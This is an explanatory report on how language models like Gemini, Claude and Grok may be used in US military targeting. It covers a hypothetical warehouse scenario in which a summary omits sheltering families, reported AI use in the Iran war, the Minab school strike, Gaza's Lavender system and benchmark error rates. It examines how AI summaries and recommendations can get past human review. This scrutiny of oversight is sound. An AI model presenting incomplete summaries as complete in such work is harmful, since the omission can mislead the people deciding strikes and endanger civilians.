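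Stanley also told Congress in writing that some of the agents on the portal provide "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict", which governs, among other things, whom and what a military may attack. A lieutenant might ask such an agent about protected buildings while studying for a course, or a planner might ask before an operation. Both would see the same confident answer, but a mistake would matter much more to the planner. Stanley did not say who consults these agents or for what purpose.

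Office use may also shape habits. The enthusiastic official whom Vincent interviewed now refuses to see staff who "haven't run" their work "through AI at least once". The official sensibly reasoned that using AI is a skill people learn by practising. Practice could also make them more careful, since someone who catches Gemini inventing a regulation will probably check the next one. But office errors often do little harm and are easy to miss, so people can use the tool for months without learning to be cautious. Glassman said he could not recall regretting it once in five months of daily use, which could mean either that Gemini served him very well or that some of its mistakes went unnoticed.

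These habits would carry over more easily if people used the same tool for secret work. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, quoted Stanley as saying that the department was looking at taking GenAI.mil to "higher classification levels". Michael, asked about civilian harm in the war with Iran, said that much of the work in a conflict is mundane, such as drafting an order for the chain of command to approve. He was speaking about AI in general, but a person who has spent a year accepting Gemini's drafts of memos might well read its draft of an order the same way.

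Staff can also copy unclassified documents onto a secret network. Suppose an employee asks Gemini to condense a 40-page unclassified survey of a foreign town into one page, and the summary omits a line recording that a clinic has moved into a former warehouse. If staff copy the summary onto the secret network, a planner may read it without knowing that a model wrote it or that the survey contained more. An AI error would then have reached someone choosing targets, even though nobody used AI for targeting.

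Office use provides no evidence about whether Gemini would be accurate at targeting. A model can write excellent job descriptions and still mistake a school for a barracks in a satellite photograph. Someone drafting a job description knows the job and can correct the draft, but an analyst looking at an unfamiliar building may have no independent way to tell that the model is wrong. The department has published no error rate for GenAI.mil, even for office work.

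## Where could a language model enter the work that leads to a strike?

A language model could enter at almost every step before the attack, because the American military prepares its strikes largely in writing. Staff write down what the commander wants, compile a file on each target, estimate how many civilians a strike might kill and brief the person who approves it. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides this process, called the joint targeting cycle, into six phases. Staff can run several phases at once, commanders may depart from the manual in exceptional circumstances, and the Pentagon may have changed some details since 2018. The manual is still a good public guide to who makes each decision and which documents they use.

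The manual predates today's language models, and Gemini's use for any of this work is unconfirmed. But the documents that staff handle in each phase show where a model could be used.

### Four kinds of targeting work

Suppose American forces are fighting a country that launches ballistic missiles from lorries. Analysts suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds some of the missiles. Summarising the intelligence reports on the warehouse is targeting support. Judging that the warehouse holds missiles is target identification. Putting it on the list of buildings to bomb tomorrow night is target selection, and dropping the bomb is the attack.

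The wording of a request can determine whether a language model is used for support, identification or selection, and an analyst could type all three kinds of request into the same window within a minute. "Summarise these 30 reports about the warehouse" is a request for support, "Which of these 40 buildings probably store missiles?" is a request for identification, and "Which five should we hit first?" is a request for selection.

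### From the commander's aims to a target file

In the first phase, the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, decides what the strikes should achieve. The commander works from the orders of the president and the defense secretary, and issues guidance on priorities, criteria for identifying targets, and who else may approve them. A language model could compare a draft of this guidance with the higher orders and point out contradictions. That seems fairly harmless, though everybody else will look for whatever the commander puts first, which in the example is missile storage.

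In target development, the second phase, analysts first study the enemy's missile force as a system of launch vehicles, fuel, storage sites, and the roads between them. They look for the parts whose loss would weaken it most. They then open an electronic folder for each candidate, with images, coordinates, written descriptions, and planning and legal notes.

Much of this work suits older software better than a language model. Image-recognition models trained on labelled pictures can find lorries and missile canisters in satellite photographs. Certified analysts measure the exact point a precision weapon should hit. Gemini can also process images, so it could describe a photograph, but its obvious use is with text. It could search thousands of reports, translate intercepted calls, merge duplicates and draft the folder's description of the target.

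The text matters because a picture often can't show what a building is for. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that a target's functional characteristics are "often difficult to discern", and that analysts have to infer them from known facts.

Thirty reports mention the warehouse or the area around it. Satellite images show long canisters arriving at night. In an intercepted call, a driver complains about unloading behind the mill. In another report, nine days old, an aid worker says that about 40 families who fled shelling now sleep in the warehouse, which the aid worker calls the old grain store by the mill.

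An analyst might ask the model for a one-page summary of the building's military use. Every sentence in the summary could be true and cite a report, yet the summary could leave out the aid worker's report because the request was about military use. It could also leave out that report if the report used a different name for the building and the search software therefore never retrieved it.

The analyst checks the citations and finds them all correct. This check can catch false statements but not omissions. To find an omission, the analyst would have to read all 30 reports, which would use up the time the model saved. So the summary goes into the folder as the description of the target.

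### How the omission gets past the early checks

Commanders can ask intelligence agencies to vet a target before it goes any further. They do so for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that civilians may also use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would overload the agencies. Nothing in the warehouse's folder suggests civilian use, so nobody asks for vetting.

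The no-strike list, another safeguard, records places that international law or the force's own rules protect, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, which they have since replaced, the regional commander approves the list and the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains data on many kinds of protected site. A makeshift shelter that families set up nine days ago won't be on the list unless somebody nominates it, which the aid worker's report gave them reason to do.

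A validation board then checks that the target serves the commander's aims and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may fight. Its members see the folder and approve the warehouse, which joins the list of valid targets. Air, land and naval commanders nominate targets from that list for a particular period, and staff rank the nominations in a draft list for the joint force commander.

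By this point, other sites probably have copies of the description. In 2018, the text of target folders was in a national database that copied its contents between hundreds of sites. An analyst at another site who finds the description in the database might mistake it for independent confirmation.

### Matching weapons and estimating civilian harm

In the third phase, staff work out which weapons would have the desired effect. They enter the target's size, shape and hardness into specialised software, along with details such as the aircraft's altitude and the angle at which the bomb falls. The software uses weapons data and physical models, and there is little reason to replace it with a language model, but one could run the software on request, explain the results or write up the options.

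The write-up can also leave out options. Suppose a model drafts three options for the warehouse, each with a different aircraft and bomb, but doesn't include watching the building for two more days. The officer could ask for that option, but with 50 other targets to deal with, may well pick one of the three.

Trained analysts estimate the harm a strike would do to civilians. The 2015 instruction sets out five levels of analysis, from an initial check to an estimate of casualties, for which analysts have tables of population density. A language model might help with the casualty estimate by finding recent reports of people moving into or out of an area, which a standard table would not show.

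According to the instruction's list of changes, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the method's first question to reflect that the damage analyst is not primarily responsible for positive identification, which means confirming what the target is. This division of labour is reasonable, since one person can't redo everybody's work. It also means that if colleagues have identified a warehouse as a missile store, the analyst accepts that and presumably has no reason to count anyone inside.

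The analyst does notice a workshop next door, where a dozen people work during the day. To protect them, the planners set the strike for two in the morning. This precaution is sensible and humane given what they know, but it means the bomb will fall when all 40 families are indoors.

The estimate also affects who makes the decision. If the expected harm exceeds a limit for the region, the defense secretary or the president decides. The estimate for the warehouse is close to zero, so the commander decides.

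### Legal review and approval

A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews the choice of targets and weapons and should be available throughout the cycle. The lawyer advises on the strike but doesn't approve it. One of the main legal questions is whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. For the warehouse, the lawyer sees a valuable target and almost no expected harm, so the lawyer has little to weigh. A language model could find the relevant rules and draft the review, but a draft based on the same folder would lack the same information.

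Target folders are long, so in the fourth phase staff condense each one into a short brief. The manual prescribes this practice, which long predates generative AI. If a language model wrote both the brief and the target description in the folder, the commander would be deciding from a model's summary of a summary that a model had also written.

A coordination board usually reviews the draft list, and the commander then approves, rejects or changes it. Say the list has 60 targets and the meeting lasts an hour, an average of one minute per target. The brief on the warehouse describes it as missile storage, with high confidence, and lists civilian casualties as unlikely, and the commander approves the target.

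The decision stayed with the commander, who had full authority to refuse and would probably have refused, or at least delayed the strike, if told about the families. But the people who built the folder received only the facts on the model's page, and everyone after them worked from the folder. Targeting support can shape an attack in this way even when a person orders it.

Human analysts also leave things out, and a tired one might have skipped the aid worker's report. But someone who has read 30 reports can answer questions about them. If the lawyer asks whether there is any sign of civilians, that analyst may remember the grain store, while an analyst who has read only the model's page will sincerely say no. And if a command uses one standard request for hundreds of folders, the same kind of fact could go missing from all of them, whereas the mistakes of many separate analysts would probably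 vary more.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff raised a similar concern in an appendix on automation, using weather data as an example. If software pulls in the data automatically, users may not understand its weaknesses or know whether a forecaster has looked at it, and may take risks based on wrong or outdated information. The Joint Chiefs advised staff to ask experts whether automated data was suitable, and wrote that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". A summary is harder to judge than a weather reading because it usually has no time stamp to show that something is wrong.

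### Execution and damage assessment

In the fifth phase, the assigned unit plans the route, timing and support for the strike. A language model could draft the plan or answer questions about a long order. Other systems handle navigation and weapon guidance.

Before attacking, the force has to positively identify the target from its sensors and check that the target is still valid. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, the force must cancel or suspend the attack. This check is a chance to save the families, because the drone's video doesn't pass through the summary. An operator watching the warehouse at dusk might see children going in, or image-recognition software might count the people at the door. At two in the morning, however, the crew sees a dark roof that matches the photograph, so they can confirm that they have the right building but not that the folder describes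 it correctly.

Staff have much less time to deal with some targets. When a missile lorry appears unexpectedly, they use what the military calls dynamic targeting. They find the lorry, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, engage it and assess the result, sometimes within minutes. The same general standards apply, though according to the manual, staff may know less about such a target before they strike. They may have time to read only a model's summary.

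In the last phase, assessment, analysts use images and mission reports to judge the physical damage, whether the target still works, what else the strike damaged and whether to attack again. A language model could merge the reports and search local news and social media in languages that few analysts read. If someone asked it to look for deaths, it could find reports of those at the warehouse within hours.

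If nobody does, the assessment may record a destroyed missile store and no observed harm to civilians. The manual describes assessment reports that update databases automatically once the command approves them. The original mistake would then look like a success, and analysts would have reason to reuse the request for the next warehouse.

### How the Maven Smart System joins the steps

In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that software already automated many parts of targeting but that no single tool covered the whole process. Palantir's Maven Smart System now comes much closer. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map-based screen that combines drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. The version at Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

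Image-recognition models mark possible targets on the screen with yellow boxes. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects one, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result. A recommendation algorithm can propose and rank the weapons. Cameron Stanley said in March 2026 that the same work used to take "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. By September the figure was "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Edwards reported that Maven has also spread to logistics, military readiness and budgeting.

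Language models enter this work through another Palantir product, its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Unpublished company documents that CSIS reviewed describe several tools. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload, so they could use it to summarise 30 reports about a warehouse. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who can't program build functions that call a language model. Those functions could then run on every new report without anyone typing a request.

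Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described a larger role to the journalist Katrina Manson. He said language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of detections from image-recognition models. An unnamed official at the same agency told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The official's figure does not measure whether the resulting decisions were better.

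Gemini could technically take Claude's old place behind these tools, since Palantir advertises its software as able to work with many models.

Using a single system could make a mistake like the one about the warehouse easier or harder to catch. If the summary on the lawyer's screen links to the original reports, the lawyer can open them in seconds, which was much harder when they were in a separate system. But when people had to copy information between eight systems, they also had eight chances to look at it. Many of them were probably too busy copying to think about what it said, so it's unclear how much safety was lost when that work was eliminated.

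### What the 18th Airborne Corps did with it

The most detailed public study of Maven in a military unit is *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise.

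In these exercises, soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, narrow them down to the lawful and valid ones, rank them and assign them to units that fire. The exercises start with simulations and end with live rounds at practice targets. Maven highlights images for intelligence analysts to review, then carries each request to the people who choose targets, on to the firing units and back to the analysts who examine the damage. General John Cogbill of the corps said the original aim was to find potential targets with AI and "digitally pass those targets to a shooter" (MeriTalk, 2024). C4ISRNET reported that passing a target this way now takes less than a minute, which seems to exclude the thinking beforehand.

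The study's best-known finding is that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the targeting cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the war that followed. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history. Even if the comparison is rough, this is a huge reduction in staff. But the corps did it in exercises, where nobody was hiding among civilians, and Probasco was studying how the military built the software, not how accurate the targeting was.

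Soldiers also switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. In one case the weather had changed, and developers worked with them to improve the software's performance. It is encouraging that users don't always defer to the machine. But they were dealing mainly with image recognition, where a soldier can often see the mistake, such as a box around a shed instead of a tank. The page about the warehouse contains no visible mistake, so the same alert soldiers could read it without noticing a problem.

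### What the military could gain

Armed forces have good reasons to want language models for this work, most obviously to reduce the clerical load. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that before such tools, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. He was probably exaggerating, but if his figures were right and software halved collection time, analysts could spend just over half their time on analysis.

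Models can also search far more evidence than people can read. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Image-recognition models sort through those images, and language models could do the same for text. In a real war, the aid worker's report might be one of 50,000 and in a language that nobody on the shift speaks, so without a model, probably no one would open it.

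Using language models in this work could help civilians. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024), by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, judged past American efforts to reduce civilian harm "incomplete or ineffective overall". Models could make a first pass at vetting every target, which the agencies don't have the staff to do. They could also search each day's reports for new shelters and clinics and suggest additions to the no-strike list.

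For the warehouse, staff might have learned about the families by also asking the model to list every sign that civilians use the building, under any name. The model that left out the aid worker's report could well have found it with that request, so whether the output reveals the families could depend on what staff ask. A command could require this second request for every target and have someone other than the original analyst read the answer. That wouldn't catch everything, but it would take very little extra work.

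The military also hopes that faster preparation will leave more time for judgement. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or quality of judgement, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. Commanders can use the time saved to think harder about each target or to attack more targets. Probasco reports that the corps' commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, and that army leaders want firing units to be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

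## What did AI systems do in recent military operations?

Gemini's use under the agreement is classified, so the closest evidence concerns two other language models, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. The US military reportedly used Claude in its January 2026 raid on Venezuela, and both models in the war with Iran that began on 28 February. Most public information about this use comes from anonymous sources or from officials who had a reason to praise the technology. Nobody has published any output from either model in these operations.

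### Claude in the capture of Maduro

In early January, American special operations forces seized Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, at his compound in Caracas. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 13 February that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters relayed the story in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not verify it.

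An Anthropic spokesperson told Fox News that the company could not comment on whether Claude was used in any specific operation, and that all uses had to comply with its policies. According to Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026), which summarised the Journal's story, an Anthropic employee had asked a counterpart at Palantir how Claude was used in the raid, which suggests that at least some people at Anthropic didn't know.

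Claude's role remains unclear. Torre News' *Pentagon used Claude AI to kidnap Maduro* (2026), a second-hand account, says Axios and the Journal both reported that the military used Claude during the operation as well as to prepare for it. That could mean translating intercepted calls while the helicopters were in the air, or updating a status report at a headquarters in the United States. Newsweek's *Pentagon Weighs Google's Gemini AI for Military Use After Anthropic Fallout* describes the military's use of Claude in general as data analysis and decision support. None of these accounts says that Claude identified a target in Venezuela.

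### Claude in the opening weeks of the Iran war

The reports about Iran are more specific. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Journal's list of Central Command's uses of Claude, including intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios.

The Washington Post, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Suggesting targets is target identification, and ranking them comes close to target selection, though people still decided what to attack.

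This doesn't show which of those things Claude did. Maven's other software could have done much of this, and it draws on databases that already hold coordinates for many sites. Claude might have found new sites in intelligence reports or written descriptions for a list that other software produced. A later Post report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), described the American version of Maven as powered "in part" by Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed only that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools".

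### What the government told a court about Grok

The clearest official statement linking a named language model to strikes is a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, on why the military needed xAI's Grok. The Justice Department submitted it on 15 June 2026, when it asked the federal court in Mississippi to dismiss a lawsuit against xAI. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued in April, alleging that the company was running gas turbines to power its data centres without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires.

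The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) states that Grok, through Maven, enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. In the original sentence, which The Debrief quoted more fully, Stanley instead credited the strikes to "MSS frontier workflows", meaning processes inside the Maven Smart System, and then called the result a testament to the efficiency that Grok had made possible.

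In the quoted passages, Stanley doesn't specify how many of the 2,000 strikes involved Grok or which 96 hours the number covers. It fits the first days of the war, since Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) put the total at more than 2,000 targets on 5 March, when the press was reporting that Maven ran on Claude. But the total had reached 5,500 by 11 March, an average of nearly 600 more a day, so the number could also fit four days in the second week.

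The government also had a motive to make Grok sound indispensable, because it was trying to keep the turbines running. Stanley was under oath and is unlikely to have invented a role for Grok in Maven. But a claim about "operational efficiency" is vague enough to be true even if Grok only saved analysts some typing. The passages The Debrief quotes don't support its own statement that Grok "fired" thousands of missiles. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* noted that the filing did not describe Grok as acting independently.

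In the declaration, Stanley called Grok one of four proprietary models able to support national security work, and xAI one of three providers equipped to sustain critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. Gemini is very probably one of the four models. Google may also be one of the three providers, but that depends on whether Stanley still counted Anthropic, which the department was then removing.

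### The pace of the strikes

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley again cited the 13,000 targets in Iran at a conference in September, and added that the strikes took 38 days. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* traces both numbers to a White House accounting of 8 April, which included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The accounting covers everything American forces struck, and officials have not said how many of those targets any AI system proposed.

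The table converts the official totals into averages. Its last column assumes that one person spends 30 minutes reviewing each target and works an eight-hour shift.

| Period | Targets | Average pace | Targets per day | Reviewers needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours (Bloomberg) | 1,000 | One every 1.4 minutes | 1,000 | About 63 |
| 96 hours (Stanley's declaration) | 2,000 | One every 2.9 minutes | 500 | About 31 |
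| 38 days (Stanley in September) | 13,000 | One every 4.2 minutes | 342 | About 21 |

A rate of one target every three or four minutes doesn't rule out proper human review. Reviewing 342 targets a day for half an hour each takes 171 working hours, which about 21 people can do in eight-hour shifts. If two analysts and a lawyer each spent half an hour on every target, the command would need about 64 people, which a headquarters running a major war can find.

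Some of the work, such as approving targets, is harder to divide among people. If one commander personally approved all 342 targets in a 12-hour day, they would have about two minutes for each. The public doesn't know how far Central Command delegated approvals.

Staff can also prepare targets long before a war, so the pace of the bombing is weak evidence of when anyone assessed them. This applies especially to the first day, when forces can attack fixed sites that analysts have studied for years, and much less to a missile lorry that appears on a road. To judge the quality of review, an outsider would need to know how many people checked each target, how long they took, and how recent their evidence was. The Pentagon has published none of this. In his May testimony, Stanley said that Maven and its companion data platform had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region "from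 weeks to hours", but that covers the whole process, not the time a person spends checking one target.

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told the September conference that the number of Maven users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. That number is also weak evidence of what AI did in military operations, because many of those users presumably work on logistics or other tasks and never review a target.

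It is also unclear how much of the pace was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies a previous limit of about 100 targets a day. But Cooper described the opening of the Iran campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003, long before Maven existed. Both can be right only if CSIS and Cooper are measuring different things, such as targets versus bombs or aircraft.

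The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, quoted by The Debrief, wrote that Central Command claimed to be using software to generate 1,000 targets an hour. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 500 people working around the clock. If the claim is accurate, staff could have carefully examined only a fraction of the targets, and the software's ranking would largely have determined which ones.

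### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. KEYT reported that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

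On 7 March, Trump said without offering evidence that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day, according to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, striking next to the school. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. As of late September, the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting.

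The most detailed public account of AI's role is also Bloomberg's, based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of that account, military records still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Maven then included the site in its recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and the software had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

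Information that could have saved the school was available. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that public sources showed a school on the base, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Analysts could have spotted the changes by comparing old and new images, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked them to. The Decoder reported that the military had also missed a note identifying the site as a school. The case resembles the imaginary warehouse, except that in Minab the main error was in the military's own records.

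In March, Semafor's sources blamed the strike on people and outdated information. Bloomberg's later account mostly agrees about the original mistake, and an official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers. A planner working with paper folders could have put the same building on a list. Maven may have made the error more credible, because a stale record looks more trustworthy when an advanced system recommends it. The faster process may also have left less time for someone to notice the mistake, though that is harder to establish.

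No public account shows that Claude had anything to do with the recommendation. Maven could have taken the site from a database and ranked it without using a language model. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is very likely true, and Bloomberg's account also describes people making the decision. But that is not very reassuring if those people had been told that the school was a military facility and nothing prompted them to check.

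Investigators submitted their findings on the Iran school strike to Central Command in April, according to KEYT. Lawmakers demanded their release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date, and two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. The Pentagon had published none of the findings by 23 October, so claims about AI's part in the strike still depend on anonymous sources.

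Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's summary. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the military's official databases. Staff have also strengthened the procedures for updating information on planned targets before an attack.

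### Does AI reduce civilian harm overall?

One strike can't show whether AI makes bombing more or less dangerous for civilians. Dorsey and Moffett cite as many as 1,700 civilian deaths in the Iran war by May, but nobody knows how many civilians would have died in a campaign of the same size without Maven. A slower campaign might also have hit fewer targets.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the American military's early use of AI in Somalia. The November investigation, conducted for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, found that civilian harm increased when the military introduced AI to its targeting. It found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. The Intercept published the investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

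This is useful evidence against the claim that AI had already made strikes safer, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the additional deaths. In 2017, the year Project Maven began, the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia and carried out more of them, which could have raised the toll by itself. The early Maven software was built to recognise objects in drone video, which is a different task from processing text with a language model.

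### Lavender and the 20-second review

Anonymous Israeli officers have said how long a person spent on each target in the war in Gaza, a figure that is missing for Iran. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews by the journalist Yuval Abraham with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a machine-learning system that scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

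One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour per name, the review would take 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work.

The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They apparently meant that one in ten of the people it marked was not a militant, which would be about 3,700 people. Responsible Statecraft calls this a "10% false positive rate", which could mislead, because the term normally means the share of innocent people whom a test wrongly flags. A 10 per cent rate in that sense would mean about 200,000 people wrongly flagged among Gaza's roughly two million residents.

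The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Part of this dispute is about what to call the software. The rest may be a difference between rules and practice, since officers under pressure can spend 20 seconds on a required examination.

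In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen sharply after the attack of October 2023, partly for transcribing and translating intercepted material. An intelligence officer told the agency about catching an error in which software had treated a list of students sitting an exam as incriminating evidence. Later reporting has not settled the claims about Lavender, and no outside investigator appears to have had access to the system's records. The 20-second figure still rests on the officers' testimony, which deserves some weight because they were describing conduct that reflected badly on themselves.

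### What carries over to Gemini?

Lavender's error rate doesn't apply to Gemini, because Lavender scored individuals from patterns in their data, whereas Gemini would mostly read documents or images, and its mistakes would differ in kind and frequency. The 20-second review was also one army's choice in one campaign. The pace of strikes in Iran depended partly on having thousands of fixed sites to attack. American forces using the same software against a small armed group in a city would probably strike far fewer targets.

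Gemini has almost the same problem with outdated records. If a database lists a school as a military facility, Gemini will probably repeat the label, as any other company's model would. It could do better if the software also supplied recent images, public maps and an instruction to look for contradictions. Maven's new checks might provide this, but the Pentagon may be running Gemini in other classified software that lacks them.

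Gemini's users would probably trust its recommendations too much as well, because insiders described this problem in two armies using different systems. But these cases came to light because something went badly wrong, so they aren't evidence of how common the problem is. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school in Minab. Whether they review a target depends on staffing and orders, which replacing Claude with Gemini would not change.

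## How often do models err at such work, and do people catch the errors?

Experiments give a rough idea of how often models err and how often reviewers notice, which the cases from Minab and Gaza can't. None of the experiments used real targeting files. The best models seldom get simple questions wrong, but they are noticeably worse with pictures than with text. Most people in the experiments kept their own answer when a computer gave them wrong advice. But if military targets are rare among the objects a model examines, even fairly low error rates can produce a target list that is more than a third civilian.

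### Reading pictures

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote the questions in families of four that share the same logic but differ in details such as wording or layout. A model earned credit for a family only if it got all four questions right on four separate attempts, so one wrong answer out of 16 lost the credit.

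The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but earned credit for only 85.8 per cent of the families on average. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third, behind two OpenAI models (Rojas, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, 2026). It got 96.8 per cent on a single try (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon, which Faisal calls Google's flagship, earned credit for 80.5 per cent of the families. Two current Gemini models can therefore differ in reliability, and a test of one is only a rough guide to the other.

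People make mistakes on these questions too. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on one attempt, worse than the leading models.

The gap between the two scores also implies that the leading models' mistakes cluster in particular questions. If a model had a 3 per cent chance of error on every answer, independently of the others, it would get all 16 right only about 61 per cent of the time, and the leaders did much better than that. An analyst who gets a wrong answer from Gemini and asks again is therefore more likely than the 3 per cent suggests to get another wrong answer. Asking again still has some value, because the leaders solved every family at least once in four attempts, and an analyst who saw two conflicting answers would know that at least one was wrong.

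Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 per cent of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23 per cent. Only 316 of the 544 questions (58 per cent) include an image, so the error rate on those was roughly twice the rate on text, if not more. More reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

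Someone would need these skills to count the lorries outside a warehouse, or to notice that a new wall separates a school from the base next to it. But the exam could overstate or understate how often models err at military work. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, had got wrong, which makes models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions. On the other hand, nobody was trying to deceive the models, whereas an army hides its missiles. Satellite and infrared images also look little like a photograph of coffee mugs.

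*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested the visual reasoning of 24 models on 522 tasks, is somewhat closer to an analyst's work. Some of its tasks require the model to infer things that the picture doesn't show, such as a quantity hidden behind an obstacle or a person's motive. Errors in these inferences made up 41 per cent of the failures, and errors in perceiving what was visible made up 53 per cent. Only 5 per cent came from faulty logic, so a model's reasoning about a building can be sound even when it has misread the image.

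The same test suggests that one model may be a poor check on another. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically 80 per cent of those models failed for the same reason. If Gemini mistakes a row of water tanks for missile canisters, ChatGPT may well make the same mistake, and an officer could take their agreement for independent confirmation.

Models can also answer a question about a picture without using the picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another visual test, checked each question without its image and removed or rewrote those whose answer could be guessed from the wording or from common assumptions. In targeting, the text accompanying an image often hints at the answer. If an analyst asks what kind of barracks a photograph shows, the model may describe a barracks because the question mentioned one.

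### Summarising long files

Summarizing documents is the most obvious use for a language model in targeting, and these tests barely measure it. The text-only questions in Humanity's First Exam involve short tasks, such as following a formatting rule or doing a few steps of arithmetic. The exam also leaves out search software and other tools, whereas a model inside Maven would depend on software to find the right reports.

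A high score on such questions doesn't show whether a summary would include the one report that matters, such as the aid worker's report about the families in the warehouse.

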